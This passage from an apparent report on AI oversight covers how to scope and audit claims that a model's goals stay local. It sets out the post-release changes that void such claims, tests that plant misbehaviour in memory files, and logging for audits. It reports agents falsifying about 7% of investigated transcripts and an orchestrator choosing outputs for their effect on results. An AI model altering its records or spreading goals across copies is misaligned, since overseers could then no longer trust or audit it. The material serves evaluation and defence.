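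A builder therefore has to say which unit is supposed to be local: the weights, one running instance, the whole scaffold, or the fleet of instances and the links between them. In the weekly emails example, a claim that the model is local would be true but would mislead the customer, who needs a claim about the scaffold. A regulator concerned about goals spreading between copies needs a claim about the fleet, which tests of single instances can't support.

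The claim should also list the changes that would void it until someone has checked again:

| Change after release | How the claim could become false | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New memory or a shared folder | One instance's goals can reach later ones | Choices between present and later payoffs, with real memory files in the input |
| Longer tasks | An episode that lasted an hour may now last a week | Where the boundary lies and what the system can affect before it |
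| Further training | The weights that passed are no longer in use | Everything that depended on the weights |
| New links between agents | Each instance can influence more of the others | Groups of connected instances |
| A new rule for choosing outputs | The whole may aim further ahead than its parts | The rule itself and the choices of the whole |

Some changes are unplanned, as when memory files grow or agents find new ways to communicate. Mallen therefore recommends auditing throughout deployment. He also suggests letting a test team control a small, perhaps random, share of a system's actions to see whether a goal planted in those actions can spread to the others.

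*Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a related test that places a model partway through work in which an earlier agent has already misbehaved, and measures whether the model continues the misbehaviour. The model could encounter the misbehaviour in the record of earlier actions, or in memory files, shared code, messages, web pages or the summaries that replace long conversations. An evaluator could test locality by giving the coding assistant a memory file from a copy known to be far-sighted and checking whether the assistant becomes more willing to give up points for later copies. Files from real use would be preferable to artificial ones, because models are getting better at noticing when someone has invented their history.

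A later check can use real files only if the operator has kept them. For each call, the logs would need to include the output, the version of the weights, and the complete input, with any hidden instructions, memory and summaries. An auditor could then replay a call with and without a suspicious note to see whether the note changed the choice. The logs should also include messages between instances, any data used for further training, and the drafts the orchestrator rejected, with their scores. An auditor who saw only the sent emails couldn't tell that the orchestrator had chosen them for their effect on the year's results.

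The agents must not be able to edit these records. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and a small fraction of the communication was missing. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

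Finally, operators would have to keep the logs for much longer than the claimed boundary, which may be expensive and may conflict with customers' privacy. One of the Anthropic incidents in the previous section went unnoticed for about seven months. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, nobody could have found the incident by searching them.
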